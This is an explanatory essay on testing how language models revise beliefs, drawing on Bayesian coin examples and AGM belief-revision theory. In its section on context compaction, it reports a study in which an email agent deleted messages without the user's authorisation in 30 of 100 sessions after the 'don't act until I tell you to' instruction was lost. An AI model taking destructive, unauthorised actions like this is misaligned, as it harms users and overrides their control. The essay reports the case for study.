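# Testing how language models revise their answers when they get new information

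## Why the same answer can hide different responses to new information

Belief revision is how an agent changes its opinions when it learns something new. Logicians and philosophers have studied it for decades, mostly for idealised reasoners. The same questions now apply to language models, the programs behind chat assistants, which take in text and continue it. A revision test records a model's answer to a question, adds new information, and compares the change in the answer with the change that logic or probability theory calls for. An answer alone does not determine how it will change, as the example of a coin shows.

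Suppose a coin lands heads with some unknown probability. An observer starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of that probability as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) for heads on the next toss. The prior has the same effect on this result as adding one head and one tail to the observed counts.

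Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that a coin lands heads by adding one head and one tail to the tosses they have seen. Ann has seen 1 head in 2 tosses, so her estimate is 2/4. Ben has seen 20 heads in 40 tosses, so his is 21/42. Both estimates equal 0.50. Then both watch 16 more tosses, and 12 land heads. Ann has now seen 13 heads in 18 tosses, so her estimate rises to 14/20, or 0.70. Ben has seen 32 heads in 56 tosses, so his rises to 33/58, or 0.57.

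| | Prediction now | After one more head | After 16 tosses, 12 heads | After 16 tosses, 4 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (1 head in 2) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Ben (20 heads in 40) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Neither has made a mistake. They followed the same rule from the same prior, and anyone comparing their answers before the new tosses would have called them identical. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this pair of records and then checks what language models do in similar situations.

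### What answer matching leaves out

Answer matching means scoring a model only by whether its answer equals a reference answer or another model's answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for a method in which a second language model checks the first model's free-form reply against the reference. Older versions compare strings of characters or have the model pick from a list of options.

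Comparing answers with a reference is the usual way of scoring because it is quick and easy to automate, while grading by human experts is slow and expensive. It can also be accurate. On hard questions from the mathematics benchmark MATH, Chandak and colleagues found that even a small matching model agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check of the answers (0.97 on a scale where 1 is full agreement), compared with 0.26 for multiple choice.

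Answer matching works well for checking what a model answers at a single moment, but it doesn't measure how firmly the model holds that answer or which information would change it.

Ann and Ben differ in firmness, and such differences can be large in practice. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 factual questions that one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, answered correctly in 30 out of 30 attempts. When they put misleading material in front of the questions, such as several other agents agreeing on a wrong name, accuracy fell to 33.8%. Some of that fall may reflect deference to a group rather than the weighing of evidence, but the model's perfect record under answer matching did not reveal that its accuracy could fall this way.

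A single number for how firmly someone holds an answer can't capture which information would change it. Suppose Ben says 0.50 because he watched forty tosses, and Carla says 0.50 because the coin's owner told her it was fair. Learning that the owner lies about his coins should make Carla doubt her answer but shouldn't affect Ben's. A run of heads might change both answers. When tosses are the only evidence, the amount of evidence does determine every later response. This makes coins convenient for testing but also a little misleading, since most beliefs have several supports that can fail separately. Belief-revision theory handles the general case with a plausibility order, a ranking of possible situations that determines what an agent believes next when new information rules out the situation it considered most plausible.

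*Belief content* is what the model currently answers or predicts on a question. *Disposition to revise* is how that content would change under each possible piece of new information. Ann and Ben have the same belief content but different dispositions to revise. "Belief" is a working label here for whatever a test measures, and it leaves open whether language models have beliefs.

### The parts of a language model that a test can reach

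A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *context* is all the text used to compute the next token, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and search results. The *model weights* are the numbers that the developer sets by training. They normally stay the same during a conversation, so any new information the model gets has to be in the context. (Model weights are unrelated to evidence weight, which is the number of new observations that a current prediction is worth.) Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, distinguish a model, which is a set of weights, from an instance, which is those weights together with a particular text in the context. Two instances of one model can hold different beliefs because they have received different evidence.

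At each step, the model assigns every possible token a *next-token probability*. A *sampled answer* is text produced by drawing tokens one at a time according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A readout is one way of measuring a model's belief, and two readouts of the same state can disagree. For example, Li and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, a record of 64 coin tosses. The record strongly changed the next-token probability of heads but barely changed the model's estimate of how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, although an ideal observer would derive both from the same belief.

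*Activations* are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes a text. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations alone, such as whether a statement is true. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the output in a chosen way.

Steering can also produce the same prediction as real evidence but a different response to new information. Li and colleagues used a steering vector to make Llama-3.1-8B predict coin tosses as if it had read a record with more heads. The steered prediction came out as intended, but after sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the difference made by steering remained, compared with 42% of the difference made by real records. A neutral passage of the same length left the steered difference in place, so the new tosses caused the loss. In Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model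 with a different architecture, the steered prediction lasted about as well as a natural one. Nobody could have told from the output before the new tosses which result to expect.

### When a summary replaces the conversation

The difference also matters outside the laboratory, often in long conversations. A context has a maximum length, called the context window. When a conversation gets close to it, many systems perform compaction, which replaces the earlier text with a shorter version. According to *Compaction*, Anthropic's documentation of this feature for its Claude models, the model writes a summary once the input passes a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens, and the system then drops every message before the summary. The default instruction is to include anything that would help to continue the task, such as the current state and the next steps, but it doesn't mention how much evidence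 supported each conclusion.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives what the summary omits. *KVMem* (2026) generalizes the problem: if two different histories produce the same summary, the model cannot recover the difference between them. For example, the line "the coin looks fair" could summarize Ann's two tosses or Ben's forty. The model's next answer will be fine either way, but it cannot tell how much the next sixteen tosses should change that answer.

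An obvious fix is to include the counts in the summary. Li and colleagues tested this with six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They compared a full record of 64 tosses with a summary that stated its exact counts, which for an ideal observer is the same evidence. They selected matched states, pairs in which the model's estimates agreed to within 0.02, and then added the same sixteen new tosses to each. In four models, estimates based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as those based on the record. In a fifth, estimates based on the record moved 2.5 times as far. This is worse than the case of Ann and Ben, who had different evidence. A simple correction factor would not fix it, because the direction of the error differs between models.

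Compaction does not have to destroy the history. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes a system that keeps every message on file and lets the model look things up when it needs them. That approach seems right, but the model still has to look in the right place at the right moment, and it has little reason to look if the summary seems complete.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, show the harm this loss can do. They asked an agent (a model that can take actions through software tools) to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." Before compaction, it deleted nothing without approval in 100 sessions. After compaction, when a message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction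 after compaction reduced the number to 13, so the missing text explains much of the failure but apparently not all of it. An instruction is not a factual belief, but the structure is the same, because the agent carried on with the same task in the same mailbox and the difference appeared only when the next message arrived.

### When the user corrects the assistant halfway

A user who corrects an assistant wants it to revise everything that depended on the mistake and nothing else. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, explain why this is hard by separating the conversation from the assistant's working state, which is its accumulated interpretation of the conversation. In their example, the assistant asks about departure times for a flight and the user replies "Not before 6 p.m." The assistant takes this to mean a flight before 6 p.m., which excludes the right flight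 and makes every later proposal wrong. When the user rejects a proposal, the assistant can't tell from the rejection which earlier interpretation was mistaken. It could discard all of them and start again, but it would lose the correct ones too, and if it carries on, it keeps the mistaken one.

A model may not act on a user's correction even when the transcript contains it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes programming tasks in which the plan, the choice of files and the half-written code still follow the assumption the user corrected. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports a related problem, that models answer too early and then rely on their own wrong attempts. Even with a memory tool, agents violated 57.5% of the applicable user preferences in the diagnostic cases of *TellOnce* (2026), which come from real corrections of coding agents.

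Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted agents 60% of the way through web tasks with a correction to the request. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, then completed more than half of the tasks. For most models, runs that never received the correction almost never succeeded, so the successes depended on using it. The failures are harder to interpret, because an agent can take in a correction perfectly and then get stuck on a web page.

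Comparing each dialogue with an undisturbed version of the same task partly avoids this problem. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) makes this comparison and finds that accuracy drops by up to roughly 30% in relative terms when the request changes partway through. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) adds a condition in which the user ends up keeping the original request. Accuracy fell by 5.55 percentage points when the user revised the request and by 8.06 points when the user kept it. Keeping the right answer was, if anything, harder than changing it, and a test with only revised requests would have missed the larger loss.

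### The order of work in a revision test

A revision test goes through five steps, and most of the ways to spoil one come from skipping a step or doing it late.

1. Choose a standard, a rule for how the answer ought to change. For the coin this is Bayes' rule, which asks for 0.70 from Ann and 0.57 from Ben. For a conclusion that follows from stated facts and rules it is logic. Without a standard there is no telling whether a large change is good reasoning or gullibility.
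2. Record the prior belief, in a named readout, before the new information arrives. To compare two states of a model, check that their answers really do match, and state the tolerance.
3. Add the information. When comparing prepared states, give an identical copy of it to each one. This is the follow-up evidence, and any difference in its wording would spoil the comparison.
4. Measure the change in the same readout as before, and set it against the change that the standard calls for.
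5. Rule out other explanations. A model may have repeated the last number in the text, given way to an insistent user, or reacted to the mere presence of more text. Li and colleagues checked for the last of these by replacing the new tosses with a short description of a town library. If an answer moves just as far after the library as after sixteen tosses, the tosses did not move it.

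## What belief-revision theory separates: what is believed and how it would change

*On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) set out the usual standard for how beliefs ought to change when an agent either holds a belief or doesn't, without degrees. The standard is called the AGM theory, after their initials. It describes an ideal reasoner, but even a complete list of her current beliefs doesn't determine what she will believe after learning something new.

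### Belief sets and how they change

An AGM agent has a *belief set* K, which contains all the sentences she accepts. The set is closed under logical consequence, meaning that it contains everything that follows from its members. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of all consequences of A. Because nobody sees all the consequences of her beliefs, the philosopher Isaac Levi, whose work in the 1970s prepared the ground for AGM, took the belief set to contain what someone is committed to believing, which is more than she actually believes.

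A belief set can change in three ways. *Expansion* adds a sentence p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). *Contraction*, written K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing. *Revision*, written K * p, adds p and removes enough of the old beliefs to keep the result consistent.

Contraction is the difficult one, because removing a sentence also means removing whatever implies it. Suppose Dora believes that today is Monday and that the bakery opens on Mondays, so she believes that the bakery is open. When she finds it closed, she has to give up at least one of her two premises, and logic doesn't determine which. In AGM, she considers the largest parts of K that don't imply that the bakery is open. One keeps the day and drops the opening hours, and another does the reverse. A *selection function* picks the best of these parts, and Dora keeps the beliefs that all the picked parts share. If she trusts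 her calendar more than her memory of the opening hours, she still believes that it is Monday, but if neither part seems better, she loses both beliefs.

Revision combines contraction with expansion. To accept p, the agent first removes its negation, ¬p, and then adds p:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

This is the *Levi identity*. The order of the two steps matters because adding p to a set that still contains ¬p would produce a contradiction, from which everything follows in classical logic. The agent would then believe every sentence, and nothing in that set would show which ones she used to believe.

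### The six basic postulates

AGM states what all revisions have in common in six basic postulates.

| Postulate | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The agent accepts everything that follows from her new beliefs. |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | She accepts the new information. |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | She adds nothing beyond the new information and what follows from it together with her old beliefs. |
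| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If the new information doesn't contradict her beliefs, she adds it and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K * p | She ends up with a contradiction only if the new information is itself contradictory. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K * p = K * q | The wording of the information makes no difference. |

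A revision operation satisfies all six postulates exactly when it can be built, through the Levi identity, from the kind of contraction that Dora carried out.

Many ways of revising beliefs satisfy all six AGM postulates, including forgetting everything except the new information and its consequences whenever there is a contradiction. Dora could find the bakery closed, forget her own address, and still satisfy the postulates. In 1999 Rohit Parikh proposed an additional condition, compatible with AGM, that protects beliefs unrelated to the new information. Without a condition like this, a model that lost half of its unrelated beliefs at every correction would get full marks on a benchmark built on the postulates.

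### What decides which belief goes

Dora's selection function needs a basis. Gärdenfors proposed that an agent's beliefs differ in *entrenchment*, which is roughly how useful each belief is in inquiry and deliberation. When the agent has to give up beliefs, it gives up the least entrenched first. A law of nature, for example, is usually more entrenched than a single observation, because it explains more.

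Logic constrains entrenchment. If p implies q, then q is at least as entrenched as p, because nobody can give up q and keep p. A conjunction is exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of its two parts. When the agent gives up p, she keeps another belief q if and only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. Since "p or q" is equivalent to "if p is false, then q", this means she keeps q if she would stand by it even without p.

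In 1988, Adam Grove described the same thing in terms of possible situations. He arranged them in nested spheres. In the middle are the situations that fit the agent's beliefs, and less plausible ones are further out. When the agent learns p, she moves to the most plausible situations in which p is true and believes whatever holds in all of them. This is the plausibility order from the first section. It yields the same revisions as entrenchment, and both satisfy two supplementary AGM postulates about conjunctions. Together, these require that if the agent's beliefs after learning p don't rule out q, learning "p and q" at once has the same result as learning p and then adding q.

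Two agents can have the same belief set but different orders. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. The same conclusions follow from Abe's beliefs as from Bob's. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

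### Why one revision doesn't settle the next

An AGM revision takes a belief set and a sentence and returns a belief set. It uses a plausibility order to do this, but it does not return a new order for the next revision. If the next piece of information is compatible with the agent's new beliefs, Vacuity requires her to add it. If it contradicts them, AGM lets her use any order that puts her current beliefs first, however little it resembles her previous order.

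In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (1997), Darwiche and Pearl argued that this makes AGM too weak, because it permits improper responses to sequences of observations. They replaced the belief set with an *epistemic state*, which consists of the belief set and whatever determines how the agent will revise it. In *Belief Revision with General Epistemic States*, Meng, Kou and Li describe it as a set of beliefs plus a set of conditional beliefs, which are beliefs about what holds if something else does. Each epistemic state S has one belief set B(S), but different states can have the same belief set.

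Moving from belief sets to epistemic states changes the Extensionality postulate. In AGM, two agents with the same belief set who apply the same revision function to the same information must end up with the same beliefs. *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (Guan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the version for epistemic states, which requires the agents to agree only if their whole states are the same. The belief set corresponds to what an agent believes, and the rest of the state determines how the agent would revise those beliefs.

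Darwiche and Pearl then added four postulates about learning p first and q afterwards. S ∘ p is the state after revising S by p. Each postulate is equivalent to a constraint on how the plausibility order may change when the agent learns p.

| | Postulate | Constraint on the order when the agent learns p |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If q implies p, then B((S ∘ p) ∘ q) = B(S ∘ q) | Situations in which p is true keep their order among themselves. |
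| C2 | If q implies ¬p, then B((S ∘ p) ∘ q) = B(S ∘ q) | Situations in which p is false keep their order among themselves. |
| C3 | If B(S ∘ q) implies p, then B((S ∘ p) ∘ q) implies p | A p-situation that was more plausible than a ¬p-situation stays more plausible. |
| C4 | If B(S ∘ q) doesn't imply ¬p, then B((S ∘ p) ∘ q) doesn't imply ¬p | A p-situation that was at least as plausible as a ¬p-situation stays at least as plausible. |

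C1 covers new information that is more specific than the old. Someone who hears that a bird is red and then that it is a red parrot should believe what she would have believed on hearing only about the red parrot. C2 applies the same rule when the new information contradicts the old, so she should believe what she would have believed on hearing only the new information. C3 and C4 prevent evidence for p from counting against p later. If learning q alone would have led her to believe p, or at least left p possible for her, the same should hold when she learns p before q.

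### Four suspects and two rules

A detective has four suspects and knows that exactly one of them is guilty. She ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, from most to least plausible, so she believes that suspect 1 did it. Then forensic evidence shows that the culprit is left-handed, and only suspects 2 and 4 are. AGM requires her to believe that suspect 2 did it, because she ranked 2 as more plausible than 4. It doesn't determine how she should now rank the others.

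Craig Boutilier proposed *natural revision* in the 1990s. It moves the most plausible situations that fit the new information to the front and changes nothing else (Liberatore, 2025, *Iterated belief revision*). *Lexicographic revision* puts every situation that fits the information ahead of every situation that doesn't, and keeps the old order within each group. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) credits this rule to Abhaya Nayak and colleagues.

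| Rule | Order after the forensic evidence | Named now | Named after suspect 2 is cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural revision | 2, 1, 3, 4 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 1 |
| Lexicographic revision | 2, 4, 1, 3 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 4 |

After the forensic evidence, the detective names suspect 2 as the culprit under either rule. Then suspect 2 turns out to have an alibi. Under natural revision, she goes back to suspect 1, who is right-handed, and so drops the forensic evidence even though the alibi doesn't contradict it. Under lexicographic revision, she keeps the evidence and turns to suspect 4, whom she had considered the least likely culprit.

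Both rules satisfy all four postulates. The left-handers, 2 and 4, keep their order in both new rankings (C1), and so do the right-handers, 1 and 3 (C2). The only left-hander that started ahead of a right-hander was 2, which was ahead of 3 and stays ahead of it in both rankings (C3). The original ranking has no ties, so C4 adds no requirement beyond C3. The postulates also hold for any other starting order. Natural revision moves only the most plausible of the situations that fit the information, so the order within each group stays the same, and lexicographic revision preserves that order by definition. Under both rules, situations that fit the information can move up relative to those that don't, but never down.

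The postulates are less restrictive than this and permit five rankings. Suspect 2 has to come first and 1 has to stay ahead of 3, but suspect 4 can go anywhere behind 2: ahead of 1, level with 1, between 1 and 3, level with 3, or last. None of the four postulates applies to the alibi. C1 and C2 don't apply because "Suspect 2 is innocent" implies neither that the culprit is left-handed nor that he is right-handed. C3 and C4 don't apply because the detective would have named suspect 1, a right-hander, if she had learned of the alibi alone.

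C1 would apply if the message were instead "the culprit is left-handed and it isn't suspect 2", and both rules would then lead to suspect 4. A test item that repeats the earlier evidence along with the correction therefore can't distinguish the two rules.

Researchers have not agreed on one rule, and which is better depends on the evidence. Nothing about the alibi casts doubt on a forensic finding, so lexicographic revision seems right here. If the left-handedness had been a rumour, going back to suspect 1 would be reasonable. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) places these choices on a wider scale. It finds that under natural revision new information keeps its priority only until newer information arrives, while under "radical" revision the agent can never give it up. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, lists restrained revision among the attempts to balance stability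 with responsiveness.

### Firmness in numbers

An order shows that suspect 1 is more plausible than suspect 2, but not by how much. Wolfgang Spohn's *ranking functions*, from 1988, give every possible situation a whole number that measures how implausible it is. At least one situation has rank 0, and the agent believes whatever holds in all situations of rank 0. The firmness of a belief is the rank of the most plausible situation in which it is false. A belief of firmness 5 is false only in situations of rank 5 or higher.

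In Spohn's rule for revision, the new information comes with a number n, which sets how firmly the agent will believe it afterwards. She lowers the ranks of all situations that fit the information by the same amount, until the lowest is 0. She then shifts the ranks of the other situations, again by the same amount, until the lowest of those is n. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) compares six numerical operations, including this rule with n fixed at 1.

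Suppose the four suspects start with ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Firmness of the forensic evidence | New ranks of suspects 1, 2, 3, 4 | Named after suspect 2 is cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 3, 2 | Suspect 1 |
| 2 | 2, 0, 4, 2 | Undecided between 1 and 4 |
| 3 | 3, 0, 5, 2 | Suspect 4 |

The two detectives can disagree because they took the evidence with different firmness. The distances between the suspects' ranks also matter. If suspect 4 had started with rank 9 instead of 3, the order would have been the same, but the detective would have turned to suspect 1 even after evidence of firmness 3. Two agents can therefore have the same beliefs and the same entire plausibility order, receive the same information with the same firmness, and still disagree two steps later.

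Ranks also allow evidence to add up. Another operation in Camargo raises the rank of every situation that doesn't fit the information by 1, then shifts all ranks until the lowest is 0 again. After one report that the culprit is left-handed, the detective with ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3 is undecided between suspects 1 and 2, and after a second report she names suspect 2. Evidence from coin tosses accumulates in a similar way under Bayes' rule. But the operation violates Success, because one report wasn't enough to make her believe that the culprit is left-handed.

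### Supposing something and learning it

It seems possible to find out how an agent would revise its beliefs by asking it. Frank Ramsey suggested in a 1929 footnote that people who argue about "if p, will q?" add p hypothetically to what they know and then argue about q. Later philosophers turned this into the *Ramsey test*, which says that an agent accepts "if p, then q" exactly when she would believe q after revising her beliefs by p. In symbols, (p ⇒ q) ∈ K if and only if q ∈ K * p. By this test, we could learn which rule a detective follows before any alibi turns up, by asking her "if suspect 2 has an alibi, who did it?"

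The symbolic version puts conditionals into the belief set, which causes a problem for contraction, the operation that should only remove beliefs. Suppose a hotel guest believes that the man next door is completely deaf. When she gives up that belief, she comes to accept that if she practises the trumpet at midnight, she will keep him awake, so contraction has added a conditional to her beliefs. Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that the Ramsey test is incompatible with a set of plausible postulates for revision. Hans Rott responded by rejecting the test. Levi kept it as a criterion for accepting conditionals but denied that they belong in the belief set. Darwiche and Pearl's epistemic states are closer to Levi's view, since they hold conditional beliefs alongside the belief set. This arrangement is also more useful for testing. If conditionals counted as belief content, two agents with different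 dispositions could never have the same content, so a test could not match them on content and compare their dispositions.

Bonanno argues in *Supposing versus learning* that asking a hypothetical question doesn't test the same thing as giving someone actual news. In his example, Bob has complained for years about his long commute and has viewed three houses. A is the closest to his work, B is the next closest, and C is larger but further away. A friend hears that Bob has made an offer on one of them and believes it was A. If asked to suppose that it wasn't A, the friend can sensibly answer B, since commuting is still Bob's main concern and chance events could have ruled out A. But if the friend learns that Bob made no offer on A, he may doubt that the commute mattered so much and conclude that Bob chose C for its size.

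According to Bonanno, supposing something differs from learning it because a supposition needs no explanation. People make it for the sake of argument and keep as many of their other beliefs as they can. News that contradicts a belief raises the question of why the belief was wrong, and the answer may overturn other beliefs as well. Robert Stalnaker had described a similar case. Someone believes that Private Jones is a coward, that the general sends only brave men into battle, and that the general is the better judge of character. If she merely supposes that Jones goes into battle, she expects him to run away, but when she learns that he has in fact gone, she concludes that he is brave. A study by Jiaying Zhao and colleagues, which Bonanno cites, provides some experimental support. In it, supposing an event changed people's probability judgements less than learning of it did.

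If this is right, a model that answers B to the hypothetical question and C after the news has not contradicted itself, because the two questions measure different things. Only the response to real news shows the disposition to revise. Hypothetical questions are easier to run and don't change the conversation, so they are still useful for finding out how a model arranges its beliefs.

### Should an agent accept everything she hears?

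Success is the most controversial of the six postulates. Critics object that it requires the agent to trust every new piece of information completely, whatever the agent believed before. Charles Cross and Richmond Thomason called this treatment of new information "capricious" because the trust is also short-lived, since the next input can overturn the accepted information as easily as any other belief.

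Bonanno replies by reading AGM as a theory of supposition. Success then amounts to the belief that if p is the case, then p is the case, which nobody can dispute. But on this reading AGM no longer describes learning, and Bonanno leaves open what postulates for learning would look like. Camargo gives the more traditional defence that the postulates describe rational revision, so people who violate them are not counterexamples. This answers objections based on how people behave, but not those based on cases where refusing to believe something is rational. For example, a model satisfies Success but reasons badly if it drops a well-supported fact because one anonymous message denies it.

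*Non-prioritized revision* gives up Success instead. In *semi-revision*, the agent accepts a contradicting sentence only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. In Makinson's *screened revision*, she has a core of beliefs that she never gives up, and she rejects any input that conflicts with it. In *credibility-limited revision*, she revises as in AGM if the input belongs to a set of credible sentences, and otherwise changes nothing. In *selective revision*, she may accept part of the input and ignore the rest.

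In several of these proposals, the agent first decides whether to accept the information and, if she does, then revises as AGM prescribes. This seems the right way to use AGM in a test, because a model that keeps its answer may have judged the source unreliable, or it may have accepted the information and failed to draw the conclusion. Only the second is a failure of revision in the AGM sense. Test writers can separate the two cases by stating in the item that the information is reliable, or by asking the model whether it accepts the information before asking what follows.

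### Getting back what was lost

Contraction has its own postulates, and the most debated is *Recovery*: K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. If the agent removes p and then adds it again, she gets back everything she believed before. The idea is that contraction should remove so little that adding p back restores the rest. This fits someone who loses and regains the belief that she has a dollar in her pocket.

In the best-known counterexample to Recovery, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend tells her that the book is a historical novel, so she gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later she learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. According to Recovery, she should now believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only source for this was the novel. This happens because the belief set is closed under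 logical consequence. While she trusted the book, her beliefs also implied "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". That sentence doesn't support the belief that Cleopatra had a child, so contraction leaves it in place. Once she believes again that Cleopatra had a child, it follows that Cleopatra had a son.

Another case makes Recovery look even less plausible. Someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. She then gives up the belief that he is a criminal, so she also has to give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. If she later learns that George is a shoplifter, she has to accept again that he is a criminal, and Recovery implies that she must also believe again that he is a mass murderer.

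Defenders of Recovery can reply that the reader did more than remove one sentence. She learned that the book was fiction, which removes her support for the son and the daughter separately, so a correct description of the case would include contracting by those beliefs too. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* also argues against the counterexamples, but grants that they contain an insight worth keeping. Another response is to use a *belief base*, which lists only the sentences that an agent holds independently, as in the case of Abe and Bob. Beliefs she derived from those sentences are dropped when they lose their support. The conditional about Cleopatra's son was never an independent belief, so she loses it when she learns the book was fiction, and Recovery correctly fails.

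For closed belief sets, Recovery is hard to avoid. One weaker-looking replacement, which allows the agent to give up a belief only if it contributes to implying p, turned out to entail Recovery. Rott and Maurice Pagnucco's *severe withdrawal* avoids Recovery but has a strange consequence: for any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other as well. If a scholar can give up her belief about where she parked and still believe that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then she can't give up the belief about Shakespeare without also losing the one about where she parked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists finding a plausible contraction for belief sets without Recovery as an open problem.

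The dispute matters for restore items, where the correct response is to return to an earlier belief. Whether a belief should return depends on whether its original support has returned, which can't be determined from the belief alone. Recovery gives the wrong answer whenever that support is still missing.

### Objections to C2

Of Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates, C2 has drawn the most criticism. Suppose someone has no idea who was at a party. A reliable friend tells her that Alice and Bob both went. Later she learns that Alice didn't go. That contradicts her friend's report, so by C2 she should believe exactly what she would have believed if her friend had never spoken. She must therefore stop believing that Bob went, even though she has learned nothing new about him.

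One defence is that the agent should process the friend's message as two separate pieces of information. This works under lexicographic revision. If she learns first that Alice went and then that Bob went, later learning that Alice didn't go leaves her belief about Bob intact. Every step satisfies C2, because "Alice didn't go" contradicts only the first report. But the result then depends on how one divides a message into sentences, which Extensionality was meant to make irrelevant. In a test written in ordinary language, the division is rarely obvious.

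The party example also shows that C2 conflicts with Parikh's relevance condition, which would protect the belief about Bob. Aravanis (2019), in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, found that a class of intuitive revision operators, including a well-known one by Mukesh Dalal, violates the Darwiche-Pearl postulates, and that Spohn's rule is incompatible with the relevance condition. These results make it hard to treat C2 as beyond question in a test. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* also shows that Recovery captures the intuitions behind C2, so anyone persuaded by the Cleopatra case against Recovery has a reason to be wary of C2 too.

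Belief revision assumes that the world stays the same while the agent learns about it. When the world itself changes, theorists call the process *update*. Suppose there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. Someone who then learns that there is a book should conclude that there is no magazine. If they instead learn that a person has just put a book on the table, a magazine may be there too. Guan and colleagues adapted the four postulates to update and found that the counterparts of C1 and C2 each contradict the standard postulates for update. A test item about a new prime minister therefore needs a different standard from one about a mistaken report of who the prime minister was.

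### States that a rule can never reach

Liberatore objects to the postulates as a whole. They constrain individual steps, but an operator can satisfy all of them and still leave an agent unable to reach some sensible states, whatever she learns and in whatever order.

Starting from complete ignorance, in which every situation is equally plausible, natural and lexicographic revision can each produce any plausibility order through a suitable series of revisions. Each can also reverse any order. But neither can make two situations equally plausible once the agent has ranked one above the other, because both rules only move situations or split groups of equally plausible ones, and never merge groups. The detective who ranks suspect 1 above suspect 2 can come to rank suspect 2 higher, but no series of revisions will make her find them equally plausible.

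Liberatore proves that no operator can return an agent to complete ignorance if the agent always believes new information and logical truths change nothing. In complete ignorance, every situation is among the most plausible, so the last piece of information must have been true in every situation. Only a logical truth meets that condition, and it changes nothing, so the agent must have been completely ignorant before receiving it.

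A defender of the postulates can reply that a theory of revision needn't cover the loss of opinions, because contraction handles that. Liberatore partly agrees, since he treats these abilities as requirements of particular applications, not universal rules. He also notes that operators can make up for each other's gaps. For example, lexicographic revision combined with an operator that flattens all distinctions among the rejected situations can reach every state except complete ignorance. The limitation matters for test items in which a retraction should leave a model with no opinion, as when the detective learns that someone fabricated the whole case file. Neither natural nor lexicographic revision can give the correct answer to such an item, so it needs contraction or a numerical rule as its standard. Spohn's numerical ranks can produce ties, as they did when the detective took the forensic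 evidence with firmness 2 and could no longer choose between suspects 1 and 4.

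## Finding out what the model believes before the new information arrives

We knew how the detective ranked the four suspects before the forensic evidence arrived, but we have no such ranking for a language model. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.60 after reading new evidence, that could be a rise from 0.30, a fall from 0.80 or no change, and only an earlier measurement can show which.

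How much a model should revise a belief can depend on its other beliefs. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a puzzle about ravens. Suppose someone has seen only black ravens and wonders whether all ravens are black. If only one object remains unseen and it turns out to be a green apple, she can be certain that they are. If billions of objects remain unseen, the apple is almost no evidence. How much she should revise her belief therefore depends on how many objects she thinks there are. A tester who hasn't asked about a model's background beliefs can mistake a reasonable answer for a bad revision.

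### Six ways to read a belief

| Readout | What the tester records | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answer | One reply | Any chat interface | One call |
| Repeated samples | How often each answer comes up | Any chat interface | Tens or hundreds of calls per question |
| Next-token probabilities | The probability of "yes" against "no" as the next word | The weights, or an interface that returns token probabilities | One pass through the model |
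| Stated probability | A number that the model writes | Any chat interface | One call, or several to average |
| Choice or tool call | An action that makes sense only given a certain belief | Any chat interface; tool calls also need a working set of tools | One call, plus the design of the options |
| Probe | The output of a classifier that reads the activations | The weights | Labelled examples, training and control experiments |

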